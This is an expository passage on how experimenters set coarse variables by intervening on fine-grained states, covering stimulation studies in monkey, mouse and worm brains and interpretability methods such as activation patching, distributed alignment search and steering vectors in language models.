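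### Electrical stimulation of motion-sensitive cortex

In the middle temporal area (MT) of a monkey's visual cortex, more than 90% of neurons respond selectively to a particular direction of motion. Neighbouring neurons prefer similar directions, so an electrode can stimulate a cluster that mostly prefers, say, upward motion. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes an experiment that used this arrangement to change what monkeys reported seeing.

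The monkeys watched a patch of dots for a second or more. Some dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, while the others moved at random. The monkeys looked towards one of two lights to report the shared direction. On a random half of the trials, the experimenters applied a weak pulsed current while the dots were visible.

They tested 62 sites in three monkeys. The current significantly changed the monkeys' choices at 30 sites, and at 29 of those it biased choices towards the direction that the stimulated neurons preferred. At one site, it had the same effect as making an extra 7.7% of the dots move in that direction, and at another, an extra 20.1%. In one case, stimulating two sites only a quarter of a millimetre apart biased the choices in opposite directions.

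This is strong evidence that activity in MT affects judgements of motion. The evidence that "activity of the upward-preferring neurons" has a single effect is weaker, because the current had no significant effect at more than half of the sites. Newsome and colleagues also didn't know exactly which neurons they had stimulated. They had checked the preferred direction of neurons along the electrode's path, but neurons a twentieth of a millimetre to either side may have preferred a different direction.

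In *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, DeAngelis and Newsome (2004) found one reason for the variable results. Many MT neurons also respond to binocular disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' images that helps animals judge depth. Although depth was irrelevant to the task, the researchers measured how strongly neurons at each of 102 sites responded to it before stimulating the site. They then showed the dots at a depth that activated the site well.

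At one site with weak depth tuning, stimulation had the same effect as an extra 38.7% of dots moving in the preferred direction. At another with strong depth tuning, it had no significant effect, although neurons at both sites were strongly tuned to direction. The same pattern held throughout two of the monkeys but not in the third:

| Monkey | Sites | Correlation between depth tuning and effect of stimulation | Dots that had to move together for reliable judgements |
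|---|---|---|---|
| S | 38 | −.69 | 21.5% |
| T | 36 | −.52 | 22.8% |
| R | 28 | −.03 | 16.1% |

For monkeys S and T, the activity of neurons that prefer a given direction is an ambiguous variable, because its effect depends on which of those neurons are active. Separating the neurons by depth tuning would make it less ambiguous. The correlations imply that depth tuning accounts for about half of the variation in the effect in monkey S and a quarter in monkey T. Separating them would make little difference for monkey R, which also needed fewer dots moving together, perhaps because it used signals from more of MT.

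The right way to group neural states can thus differ between animals, even for the same brain area and task. It also depends on the effect being studied. When monkey T later judged depth instead of direction, stimulation tended to affect its judgments more at sites with strong depth tuning.

### Which patterns a brain can produce

In a brain–computer interface, experimenters choose the formula that converts neural activity into the velocity of a cursor. All patterns of activity that give the same velocity therefore have the same effect on the cursor, but the animal may not be able to produce all of them.

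In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) recorded from 85 to 91 electrodes in the motor cortex of each of two monkeys. The firing rates of neurons there tend to rise and fall together, so the recorded patterns lay close to a space of only about ten dimensions, which the researchers call the intrinsic manifold. In a simple example with three neurons, the first two always fire at the same rate. A monkey could control a cursor whose speed is the first neuron's rate minus the third's, but to control one whose speed is the first neuron's rate minus the second's, it would have to learn to make those two neurons fire at different rates.

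In each session, the monkeys first moved the cursor with a formula that suited their usual activity, then the researchers changed the formula. In 42 sessions, the monkeys could regain control by using their usual patterns in a new way, and they largely did so within hours. In the other 54 sessions, regaining control required patterns outside the manifold, and the monkeys made little progress. When the researchers restored the original formula, the monkeys were briefly worse at using it after the first kind of change but not after the second, which also suggests that they had learned to adapt only to the first kind.

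Sadtler and colleagues made sure that the two kinds of change were equally disruptive at the start and required similar adjustments from individual neurons. The difference is therefore most likely due to the circuit's difficulty in producing the unfamiliar patterns. The researchers suggest that practice over several days might make more of these patterns available.

So two neural states can have exactly the same effect on the cursor, but only one of them may be within the monkey's reach.

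### Perturbations inside and outside the natural range

Mehrdad Jazayeri and Arash Afraz (2017) made this distinction central to interpreting experiments that perturb the brain. A perturbation inside the natural range produces a pattern that also occurs naturally, so its result is direct evidence about what that pattern does in ordinary behaviour. A perturbation outside the range can still show that one area influences another, or how a circuit recovers from a disturbance, but the neurons that receive the signal may respond in a way they never normally would.

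Suppose the coarse variable is the sum of the firing rates of the two neurons that always fire at the same rate in ordinary activity, so that a sum of 10 means 5 and 5. An experimenter who stimulates only the first neuron might produce 10 and 0. This makes no difference if the next cell responds only to the sum, but if that cell fires only when both neurons are active, the same sum now has a different effect. As with the wire's untested voltages, recordings of ordinary activity aren't enough to determine which case holds. The same question arises in artificial neural networks when an intervention produces an off-distribution activation, an internal state that ordinary inputs don't produce.

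Electrical stimulation in MT probably produced unnatural patterns of activity, because it made many nearby neurons respond to the same train of 200 pulses a second. Even so, the monkeys' choices changed much as they would have if more dots had moved in the neurons' preferred direction. However, the monkeys could report only one of two directions, so they couldn't show whether the stimulation also made the dots look strange.

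Keeping a coarse variable within its natural range doesn't guarantee that it has a well-defined effect either. MT neurons with and without depth tuning are both active in ordinary vision, but in two of the monkeys, stimulating one type had a different effect from stimulating the other.

### Moving activity along a line attractor

A line attractor is a continuous row of resting states. A push along the line leaves the system near its new position, while after a push off the line it returns to the line. A circuit like this could store a quantity that changes gradually, such as how aggressive an animal is. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* reported signs of a line attractor in a small region of the mouse brain. The evidence came only from recordings, so the pattern might have reflected signals from elsewhere in the brain.

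Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, tested this by stimulating individual neurons with light. The equipment requires the mouse's head to stay still, so instead of fighting, the mice watched other mice fight, which activates many of the same neurons. The researchers recorded this activity and fitted a model to it with a slow direction, along the line, and a fast direction, across it. They then removed the other mice and used a hologram, a pattern of laser light, to activate five chosen neurons at once.

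In eight mice, the experimenters activated five neurons that contributed strongly to the slow direction, using two-second pulses 20 seconds apart. Each of the first few pulses moved the activity further along the line. Between pulses, the activity declined slowly but did not return to where it began. In seven mice, they activated five neurons that contributed to the fast direction. This briefly pushed the activity off the line, and it then returned to about the same position.

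In a further test, the researchers moved the activity along the line and then pushed it off. It returned to its new position instead of the original one, which indicates that the circuit can rest at more than one point. Activating neurons that belonged to neither direction didn't move the activity along the line or off it.

Given these results, position along the line has a fairly determinate effect on later position. Two states that differ in the fast direction can still be in about the same place 20 seconds later. A description that leaves out the fast direction therefore loses little over that time, but it would lose a lot over a fraction of a second.

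The evidence is less complete for different ways of reaching the same position. In each mouse, the researchers chose neurons that contributed strongly and responded reliably to light, but they didn't compare different sets of five that moved the activity equally far. Stimulating single slow neurons also made other slow neurons more active, but only about 36% of the pairs tested had a clearly strong connection. The choice of neurons may therefore matter. A direct test would use several sets to bring the activity to the same position and compare how quickly it declines.

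The experiment also provides little evidence about aggression itself. Stimulation didn't noticeably change the behaviour of the restrained mice, so it didn't show that position affects behaviour. It is also uncertain what position represents. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* interprets it as the intensity of an aggressive state, but acknowledges that this is hard to separate from the sex of the intruder, because male mice attack only other males. Vinograd and colleagues show that the circuit can hold a position, which is compatible with either interpretation.

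Position along the line is a weighted combination of the neurons' activity, and the weights matter. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reports a similar line in female mice, where activity along it gradually increases during mating. The combined signal from all the recorded cells doesn't show this increase, so a researcher who used overall activity as the coarse variable would have missed it.

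### The cognitive states of a worm

The experiments on mice started with a variable the researchers had already identified. Grosse-Wentrup, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Neuro-cognitive multilevel causal modeling*, instead derive coarse states from neural activity and behaviour together. They define a cognitive state as a group of neural states that meets two conditions. First, the probability of each behaviour must be the same whichever neural state in the group is set, so the cognitive state has a determinate effect on behaviour. Second, the probability of moving to each cognitive state at the next step must also be the same, which is strong lumpability under intervention.

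In their simplest example, an animal has four neural states. It moves, feeds and rests with one set of probabilities in the first two states, and with another set in the last two. If the two states in each pair are also equally likely to switch to the other pair, the animal has two cognitive states, which we might call foraging and recuperating. A small change to one of the switching probabilities could break this equality without changing how likely the animal is to move, feed or rest in each neural state.

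Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues applied the idea to *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. They used 18-minute recordings of 107 to 131 neurons in each of five worms. The worms couldn't move, so an earlier team had used a few neurons with known links to behaviour to infer what each worm would have been doing. The inferred behaviours included forward crawling, two kinds of turn and several kinds of reversal.

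The method has three steps. First, simple classifiers estimate how likely each behaviour is, given the activity of the other neurons. These classifiers identified the behaviour correctly about 92% of the time. Second, a clustering algorithm groups neural states with similar estimates, and these groups become the candidate cognitive states. Third, a statistical test checks whether the previous cognitive state helps predict the next one once the current state is known. If it doesn't, the sequence is memoryless, and the researchers accept the grouping.

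In the third worm, the behavioural labels did not distinguish slowing during forward runs from slowing during pirouettes, which are repeated reversals and turns. The sequence of labels was not memoryless, because what the worm did after slowing depended on which way it had turned before. Using a model with three cognitive states, the method put the two kinds of slowing in separate states. Biologists already knew of both patterns of movement, but the algorithm had no information about them.

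The test is weaker evidence than it seems. For each number of states, Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues ran the clustering 100 times and kept the run with the least evidence of memory. If each run had a 10% chance of passing and the runs were independent, at least one would pass more than 99.9% of the time. Models with two or 20 states still failed, so the test can rule out some models, but every number from three to 19 passed. They acknowledge that a lack of evidence for memory doesn't prove that there is none.

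A memoryless sequence also doesn't guarantee the second condition. The four-state system that imitates coin tosses is a counterexample, because setting its group has an ambiguous effect. Memorylessness does imply a determinate effect if the process is stationary and looks statistically the same forwards and backwards, but the worm's behaviour doesn't look the same in both directions. In a pirouette, for instance, the worm goes from a sustained reversal to a turn, slows down, then reverses again, and it rarely goes through these stages in the opposite order.

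Only interventions could show whether cognitive states cause behaviour, and these recordings include none. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues therefore claim only an observational link between cognitive states and behaviour, though they claim a causal link between successive cognitive states. They also note that, by the Causal Coarsening Theorem, an experimenter might need only about as many interventions as there are cognitive states.

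The researchers use their model to propose an experiment. During a sustained reversal, the third worm was 18 times more likely to begin a turn towards its ventral side in one cognitive state than in another. To move a worm between such states, they suggest changing each neuron's activity by the difference between its averages in the two states. Across the five worms, this means making a pair of neurons called AVB more active and a pair called AVE less active, which should make a turn more likely. But adding an average difference to a particular neural state may produce a pattern that the worm never reaches by itself, so a failed experiment might show only that the perturbation was unnatural.

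### Mental states from dynamics alone

Harald Atmanspacher, Peter beim Graben and Carsten Allefeld had earlier proposed deriving mental states from the brain's dynamics. Without using behaviour to define the groups, researchers divide the possible brain states into groups that follow a dynamical rule of their own, and then ask whether these groups correspond to mental states. Allefeld, Atmanspacher and a colleague applied a version of this method to an EEG recording.

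The two approaches can group neural states differently. If two states lead to the same future activity but different movements, a grouping based on dynamics alone may combine them, whereas one that includes behaviour must separate them. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues accept that their cognitive states depend on which behaviours the scientist chooses to label. Using dynamics alone avoids this choice, but the groups may be of little use for predicting what an animal will do.

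Both approaches still require interventions. Like the left and right halves of the tent map, a division of brain states could describe undisturbed activity very well and still have ambiguous effects when a researcher stimulates the brain.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

A variable may have a well-defined causal effect without being a meaningful higher-level property of the system. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* describes how Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor. Although they could observe every part of the chip, they failed to recover its meaningful higher-level properties. When they disabled single transistors in a simulation of the chip, they found some that were necessary for one video game but not for the others.

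A transistor can be necessary for only one game to start without representing that game. Suppose a transistor helps the chip carry a 1 when it adds two numbers, and only one game needs to carry a 1 as it starts. Disabling the transistor stops only that game. The effect is real and the same every time, but the transistor's function is to help carry digits. An experimenter could discover this by setting the carry to 0 or 1 during many different additions and checking the sums. The carry has the same effect on the sum in every game, but its effect on whether a game starts depends on the program.

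A common objection is that brains are not much like microprocessors, because they have many neurons with similar roles, can often compensate for damage, and seldom depend on a single cell. Neuroscientists also combine lesions with other methods. Newsome and colleagues found that a small lesion in MT made monkeys need three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge their direction, but didn't affect their ability to see faint stationary patterns. They recognised that the lesion result didn't show what MT contributes, since MT might only give a general boost to another area that judges direction. Their recordings then showed that single MT neurons carry enough information about direction to account for the monkeys' judgements, and the stimulation experiment showed that changing MT activity changes those judgements as expected.

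The objection is a good reason not to expect a brain to respond to damage as a chip does. But it doesn't justify inferring a function from a lesion, because disabling a thousand neurons that jointly carry a digit would be just as misleading as disabling one transistor. The stimulation experiments are more informative because they test a prediction about the direction of the change as well as whether there is one. A lesion experiment compares normal activity with none, and many different coarse variables could explain the same loss.

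## How interpretability tools set a concept

In an artificial neural network, the microvariables are internal numbers that researchers can read and set exactly. The list of these numbers at one point in the network is called an activation. The macrovariables are concepts, such as whether a film review is positive or which of two names comes first in a sentence. Many activations correspond to the same value of a concept, so setting the concept requires choosing one of them. Interpretability tools differ in which activation they produce.

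Most of the experiments below use language models, which represent each word as a long list of numbers. Each layer adds its output to this list, and the running total is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from one word's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately.

### Copying, adding and decoding

Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses this example to explain activation patching, also called an interchange intervention. A researcher runs the model on the first sentence (the source) and saves the activation at one point. The researcher then runs the model on the second sentence (the base), replacing the activation at that point with the saved one. If the model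 now answers "Paris", that point probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

Copying a whole activation transfers every concept in it, so researchers often copy only a part. Single neurons may be the wrong parts to copy. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its two hidden neurons are h₁ = .94p − .34q and h₂ = .34p + .94q, and it outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. If p is 0 and q is 1, switching p to 1 should make the output true. But copying h₁ from a run in which both inputs are 1 gives a sum of .60 + .94 = 1.54, so the output remains false. The neurons hold p and q rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating the activation back gives p and q as separate coordinates, and copying the p coordinate makes the output true.

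Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation from data. Let A be the alignment map that re-expresses an activation, and D a matrix that keeps the coordinates assigned to the concept and sets the rest to zero. The new activation is

ĥ = A⁻¹((I − D)·A(h_base) + D·A(h_source)),

where I is the identity matrix. The concept's coordinates come from the source and all the others from the base. Training leaves the network itself unchanged and adjusts A to make the network more likely to give the output that a high-level causal model predicts. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new interventions after which the network gives that output.

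Geiger and colleagues trained a network to judge whether w = x and y = z are both true or both false, and found an alignment with 100% accuracy for the two intermediate equalities. They also reached 100% on a language task, for a variable that records whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the supposed entailment variable turned out to consist of separate representations of the two words, so the perfect score didn't show that the network had computed the relation between them. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to learn how many coordinates a concept needs. Researchers usually keep A linear, since Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that an unrestricted map can align almost any network with any algorithm.

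A steering vector doesn't need a source input for each intervention. The researcher averages the activations of inputs with the concept, subtracts the average for inputs without it, and adds the difference δ to any activation:

ĥ = h + sδ,

where s is the strength.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The researcher changes the value of one feature and converts the result back into an activation. This conversion is linear, so the change adds a multiple of that feature's fixed direction to the reconstructed activation. But the reconstruction is imperfect, so substituting it for the original activation changes the network's state even when no feature is changed.

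### One concept value, several activations

Suppose an activation has two numbers and a concept is "on" when the first is at least 1. The natural activations are (0, 0) and (0, 2) with the concept off, and (2, 1) and (2, 3) with it on. A researcher starts from (0, 0) and turns the concept on in five ways:

| Intervention | New activation | First number minus second |
|---|---|---|
| copy the whole activation (2, 3) | (2, 3) | −1 |
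| copy only the first number | (2, 0) | 2 |
| add the average difference, (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 1 |
| add three times that difference | (6, 3) | 3 |
| add a feature with direction (2, −1) | (2, −1) | 3 |

A later unit that responds only to whether the first number is at least 1 will respond the same way to all five. But a unit that fires when the first number exceeds the second by more than 1.5 will fire after three of them, even though it never fires on a natural activation. "Turn the concept on" is then as ambiguous as "set total cholesterol to medium", because the effect depends on which of the five is used.

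### Why patching leaves the natural range

Interventions on a network can produce off-distribution activations, just as stimulating a brain can produce unnatural patterns. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that copying coordinates will produce off-distribution activations for almost every possible shape of the cloud of natural activations.

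Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but copying the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. More generally, for any combination of values that the coordinates can take separately, some natural activation has the first value, another has the second, and so on. If copying never leaves the cloud of natural activations, we can copy these values into one activation, one at a time, and the result will still be in the cloud. The cloud must therefore contain every such combination. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the coordinate axes do.

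The theorem shows that some patches must leave the cloud, but not how many or how far. A tilted box is also safe if the alignment map first rotates it to align with the axes. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) uses a similar idea. Its method searches for parts of the activation that carry little information about one another, rather than parts with the largest effect, because nearly independent parts can be recombined fairly freely.

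Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move activations in practice. They tested average-difference vectors and a sparse autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, and DAS in the setting of *Interpretability at Scale*. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the average distance that one set of activations would have to move to match another. All three methods produced activations further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. For the autoencoder, this was true of reconstructions with no feature changed. Grant and colleagues don't infer that conclusions drawn with these methods are wrong, because distance alone doesn't show whether the network responds differently.

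### Harmless differences

Suppose a later layer uses only the sign of a coordinate b, and b normally rises and falls with another coordinate a. Written as (a, b), natural activations include (1, 1) and (10, 10). Copying b from the first into the second gives (10, 1), a combination that never occurs naturally. The network's output doesn't change, because 1 and 10 are both positive.

This is again the condition for a determinate effect, with every positive value of b as a permitted realisation. Grant and colleagues call an unnatural difference harmless when it lies in the "behavioral null-space", the set of changes that don't affect the later computation. Whether a difference is harmless depends on the claim being made, since a change with no effect on the final output may still alter the intermediate steps. Such a change could undermine an account of how the intermediate layers use b, but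 not the claim that b controls the output.

### A steering vector that takes two routes

Grant and colleagues also constructed a small network in which steering works for the wrong reason. An activation (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) feeds three units, each of which outputs zero if its total is negative (a ReLU, or rectified linear unit):

- unit 1: .75h₁ + .25h₂ + .5h₄ − .5
- unit 2: h₂ − .5
- unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

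The network assigns an input to class A if the three outputs add up to more than zero, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. Subtracting the average for B from the average for A gives the steering vector (.5, .5, 0, −.5).

| Input | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | .25 | 0 | 0 | .25 |
| second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | .5 | 0 | .5 |
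| first B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first B, steered | (.5, .5, 1, −.5) | 0 | 0 | .5 | .5 |
| second B, steered | (.5, .5, 1, .5) | .25 | 0 | 0 | .25 |

Steering changes the output to A for both B inputs, so a researcher who looked only at the output would count two successes. For the second B input, the change happens through unit 1, which natural A inputs also use. For the first, it happens through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. Grant and colleagues call such a route a hidden pathway.

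The effect of steering depends on its strength. The second B input becomes A at any positive strength, but the first does so only above two-thirds of full strength. Above four-thirds, unit 3 fires for both inputs. At double strength, unit 3 supplies 80% of the total for the first input and half for the second. Stronger steering therefore gives a more confident answer but relies more on a unit that the network never normally uses. Grant and colleagues note that some published experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15.

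Grant and colleagues suggest checking such results by moving the steered activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations. In this network, that mixture is (.5, .5, 1, 0), where unit 3 becomes inactive and the network no longer classifies the input as A. They take this as confirmation that the flip depended on the unnatural activation, but this mixture is the average of the two natural A activations, and the network doesn't classify that average as A. The check would also reject the second B input, which used a normal route. Looking directly at which units become active seems safer, and Grant and colleagues also recommend this.

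### Dormant changes

An intervention can also look successful in one context and fail in another. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number v that represents the context. The score for A is now unit 1 + unit 2 + half of unit 3, the score for B is always .25, and the score for C is unit 3 + v − 1. The network chooses the class with the highest score, or A if A and B tie for highest.

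For the first B input after steering, A scores .25 and C scores v − .5. When v is 0, the network answers A, as intended. When v is .9, C scores .4, so the network answers C. Unit 3 is inactive on natural inputs, so for those the network can answer C only if v exceeds 1.25. Steering has made the network more sensitive to context, and no experiment with v below .75 would reveal this.

Ruling out such dormant changes would mean testing every context, which isn't feasible. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural range and testing it in varied contexts. Staying near natural activations seems the more useful precaution for contexts nobody has thought to test.

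### Training interventions to stay close

Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training to keep the activations it produces closer to natural ones. For each intervention, they average natural activations that already have the intended values of all the concepts, and use this average as a target. The penalty increases with the new activation's distance from the target and with the difference in direction between them. In the setting of *Interpretability at Scale*, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange accuracy.

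A more detailed study of the penalty used simulated activations with two meaningful coordinates, arranged in a two-by-five grid of classes, and 16 coordinates of noise. One alignment map was trained only to produce the right outputs, and another only to stay near the targets. The distance from natural activations, measured along the meaningful coordinates, was .032 for the first map and .007 for the second. Their accuracy on held-out classes was about the same, at .997 and .9988. So two interventions can score about the same on accuracy, the usual measure, even when one moves activations more than four times as far from the natural range.

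The map trained to stay near the targets also worked better on unfamiliar classes. Grant and colleagues trained maps on a tightly spaced group of classes and tested them on a widely spaced group, or the reverse. Across 30 training runs, distance from natural activations accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the group not used in training. But accuracy fell by only .34 per unit of distance, so a reduction from .032 to .007 would correspond to a gain of less than one percentage point. The runs also used three different training objectives, which may have affected accuracy independently of distance. Grant and colleagues say only that the penalty lowers the risk of hidden pathways.

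### The subspace-patching dispute

Makelov and colleagues had described a hidden pathway in DAS two years earlier. In their simplest example, a network copies its input x by setting three neurons to (x, 0, x) and outputting the third plus twice the second. Only the third neuron carries the signal. The first is disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it, and the second is dormant because it could change the output but is always 0.

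Patching along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, from an input of 5 into an input of 1, changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the disconnected neuron differs between the two inputs, and the patch converts part of that difference into activity in the dormant neuron. The result could be mistaken for evidence that this direction stores the input.

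Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then has John giving something to an unnamed person, the model fills in "Mary". Earlier work had shown that it uses the order of the names to choose. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name order in the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream just after that layer. They then patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders and measured how far the log odds of the right name over the wrong one fell. A fall of more than 100% means that the wrong name became more likely on average.

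| What the patch copies | Fall in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer, yet copying one direction within it removed almost half of the preference for that answer. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that has no effect on later layers. The MLP's 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no such effect. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test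 when they removed the part that has no effect on the three attention heads chiefly responsible for the task.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". In their view, natural activations usually vary in directions that later layers ignore, and the patching results are facts about that geometry. They also argue that the test can reject a good direction. In the copying network, patching the third neuron's value from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 gives an output of 5. After they remove the disconnected part of that neuron's direction, the output is 1.8 by their calculation.

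That calculation holds only if what remains of the direction keeps its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale the remainder to length 1 before patching along it, which makes the output 5 again. The prediction in a footnote of the reply that rescaling would widen the gap is wrong. The test still can't distinguish the two directions in the copying network, because removing the disconnected part turns the illusory direction into the same line, so both pass. In GPT-2, the MLP has 768 outputs instead of one, so the test can give different results for different directions.

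Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They see an accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, since the model gets the original task right 91.6% of the time. They point out that log odds can shift while the answer stays the same. If the model gives the right name a probability of .505 and a patch lowers it to .5025, the preference has fallen by half. They also criticise a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, because it trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. A direction could pass that test by encoding only "give the source's answer".

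Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the point about accuracy. Several parts of GPT-2 contribute to the answer, so they regard a direction that reliably removes half the preference as important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. This seems right for their purpose, since they claimed that DAS can make the MLP look as if it stores name order, not that it does.

The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues reproduced the main result, with accuracies of 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order. Makelov and colleagues accept that their labels are somewhat arbitrary in the copying network, since a rotation of its neurons would swap the illusory and faithful directions. They reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream. The remaining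 disagreement is largely about what a patch is evidence of. The MLP patch changes the output, but through an activation that the network doesn't normally reach, so it reveals little about what the MLP does on ordinary inputs.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the table above, both learned directions have a larger effect than the whole activation that contains them. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen and show that it is common. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w describe how sensitive the output is to each coordinate. For small changes, copying the whole activation changes the output by w·Δ, and copying along a direction d of length 1 changes it by (w·d)(d·Δ). The effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole activation, so one direction can have a larger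 effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

For example, let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Copying everything changes the output by 1. Copying along the line halfway between Δ and w changes it by 1.207, and copying along the perpendicular line changes it by −.207. Copying along the halfway line has a larger effect than copying everything because it also changes the second coordinate, which is the same in both inputs. If w is (0, 1) instead, copying everything has no effect, but copying along the halfway line still changes the output by .5. Makelov and colleagues described this pattern.

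When a task has only two possible answers, the largest effect of any direction just before the output is about ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the whole activation, where θ is the angle between the average change in activation and w. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees across such tasks, which gives a factor of about 3.3.

Just before a language model's output, copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input. In tests on 90 tasks in fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters, DAS with its usual training objective exceeded this effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, by a median factor of between 1.64 and 3.00, depending on the model. Retraining DAS from the same starting directions to match the effect of changing the input brought the median result within 3% of that target. A researcher can therefore make the effect of "the same concept" two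 or three times as large by choosing a different training objective.

The excess also appeared deeper in the network. In six models with up to a billion parameters, DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 points. At 4,300 points, DAS had an effect even though copying the whole activation, alone or with one other part of the same layer, had no significant positive effect. Half of these effects were below 4% of the effect of changing the whole input, but one in ten exceeded 43%. Training DAS to match the whole activation's effect at each point again removed most of the excess.

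Much of the excess inside the network depends on attention. Patching along a learned direction can make a later position attend more to the patched word, even where copying the word's whole activation doesn't. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention at its original values, 58% of the total excess disappeared, while whole-activation patches kept 90% of their effect.

Whole-activation patching is also an imperfect standard. At a single position, it combines one word's activation from the source with the rest of the sentence from the base, and this combination may be unnatural. In one model, copying the activations of two words had about 120% of the effect of changing the entire input. A direction can also have a larger effect than the whole activation without being illusory. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated has a larger effect than the whole activation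 (140.7% against 123.6%), whereas the illusory direction in the copying network has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. The comparison is a good check on the size of an effect, but finding its route requires other tests, such as holding attention fixed or removing disconnected parts.

### How stable the effects are

Name order in GPT-2 is one of the clearer successes. Makelov and colleagues found a direction for it in two independent ways. The first, DAS, used only the model's answers, while the second calculated which change in the residual stream would most shift the attention of three heads between the names. The two directions had a cosine similarity of .78, compared with about .03 for random ones, and their effects were similar, at 140.7% and 111.5%. The test used different names, objects and sentence templates from those used to train DAS. Wu and colleagues also report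 interchange accuracies of around 85% on a simple reasoning task in Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, including in tests outside the training domain.

Simpler methods can also agree. When Tanyel and Ayvaz copied along the average difference between two classes, with no training, the summed effect was 88% of the effect of copying the whole activation. Copying along the direction to which the output is most sensitive gave 93%, but copying along the direction halfway between the two gave 211%. The choice of direction can therefore matter even when each direction carries the concept in some sense, and a researcher who compared only the first two would miss this.

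An effect that generalises may still be inflated. On new prompts from RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about cities and other subjects, the direction found by the usual DAS had a larger effect than changing the input in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction clearly could. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences used a different construction or template, so the size of the effect also depends on the context. Larger models don't seem to avoid the problem, since the excess grew with size within the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama families.

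*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) gives stronger evidence because it compares a chosen subspace with controls of the same size. The experiment moved parts of activations between a language model and a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning. The two models' accuracy differed by about 22 percentage points on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The researchers fixed the size of the "think subspace" and the layers to patch before seeing any results on these problems.

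| Eight dimensions copied | Original into trained model | Trained into original model |
|---|---|---|
| "think subspace" | −16.7 points | +11.1 points |
| dimensions with the most variation | −5.0 points | +5.6 points |
| random dimensions | +0.6 points | +2.2 points |

The chosen subspace had a far larger effect than random dimensions, and the effect had the expected sign in both directions. But the subspace accounted for 75% of the difference between the models in one direction and only 50% in the other, so the effect of these coordinates depended on the rest of the network. The dimensions with the most variation accounted for about a quarter of the difference, so some of the subspace's effect may not be specific to thinking.

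*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) uses a similar safeguard, counting only the part of a DAS subspace's effect beyond what a random subspace and a simpler patch achieve. It also tests whether the subspace transfers to types of example it wasn't trained on. Successful transfer is harder to explain as overfitting than success on the original task.

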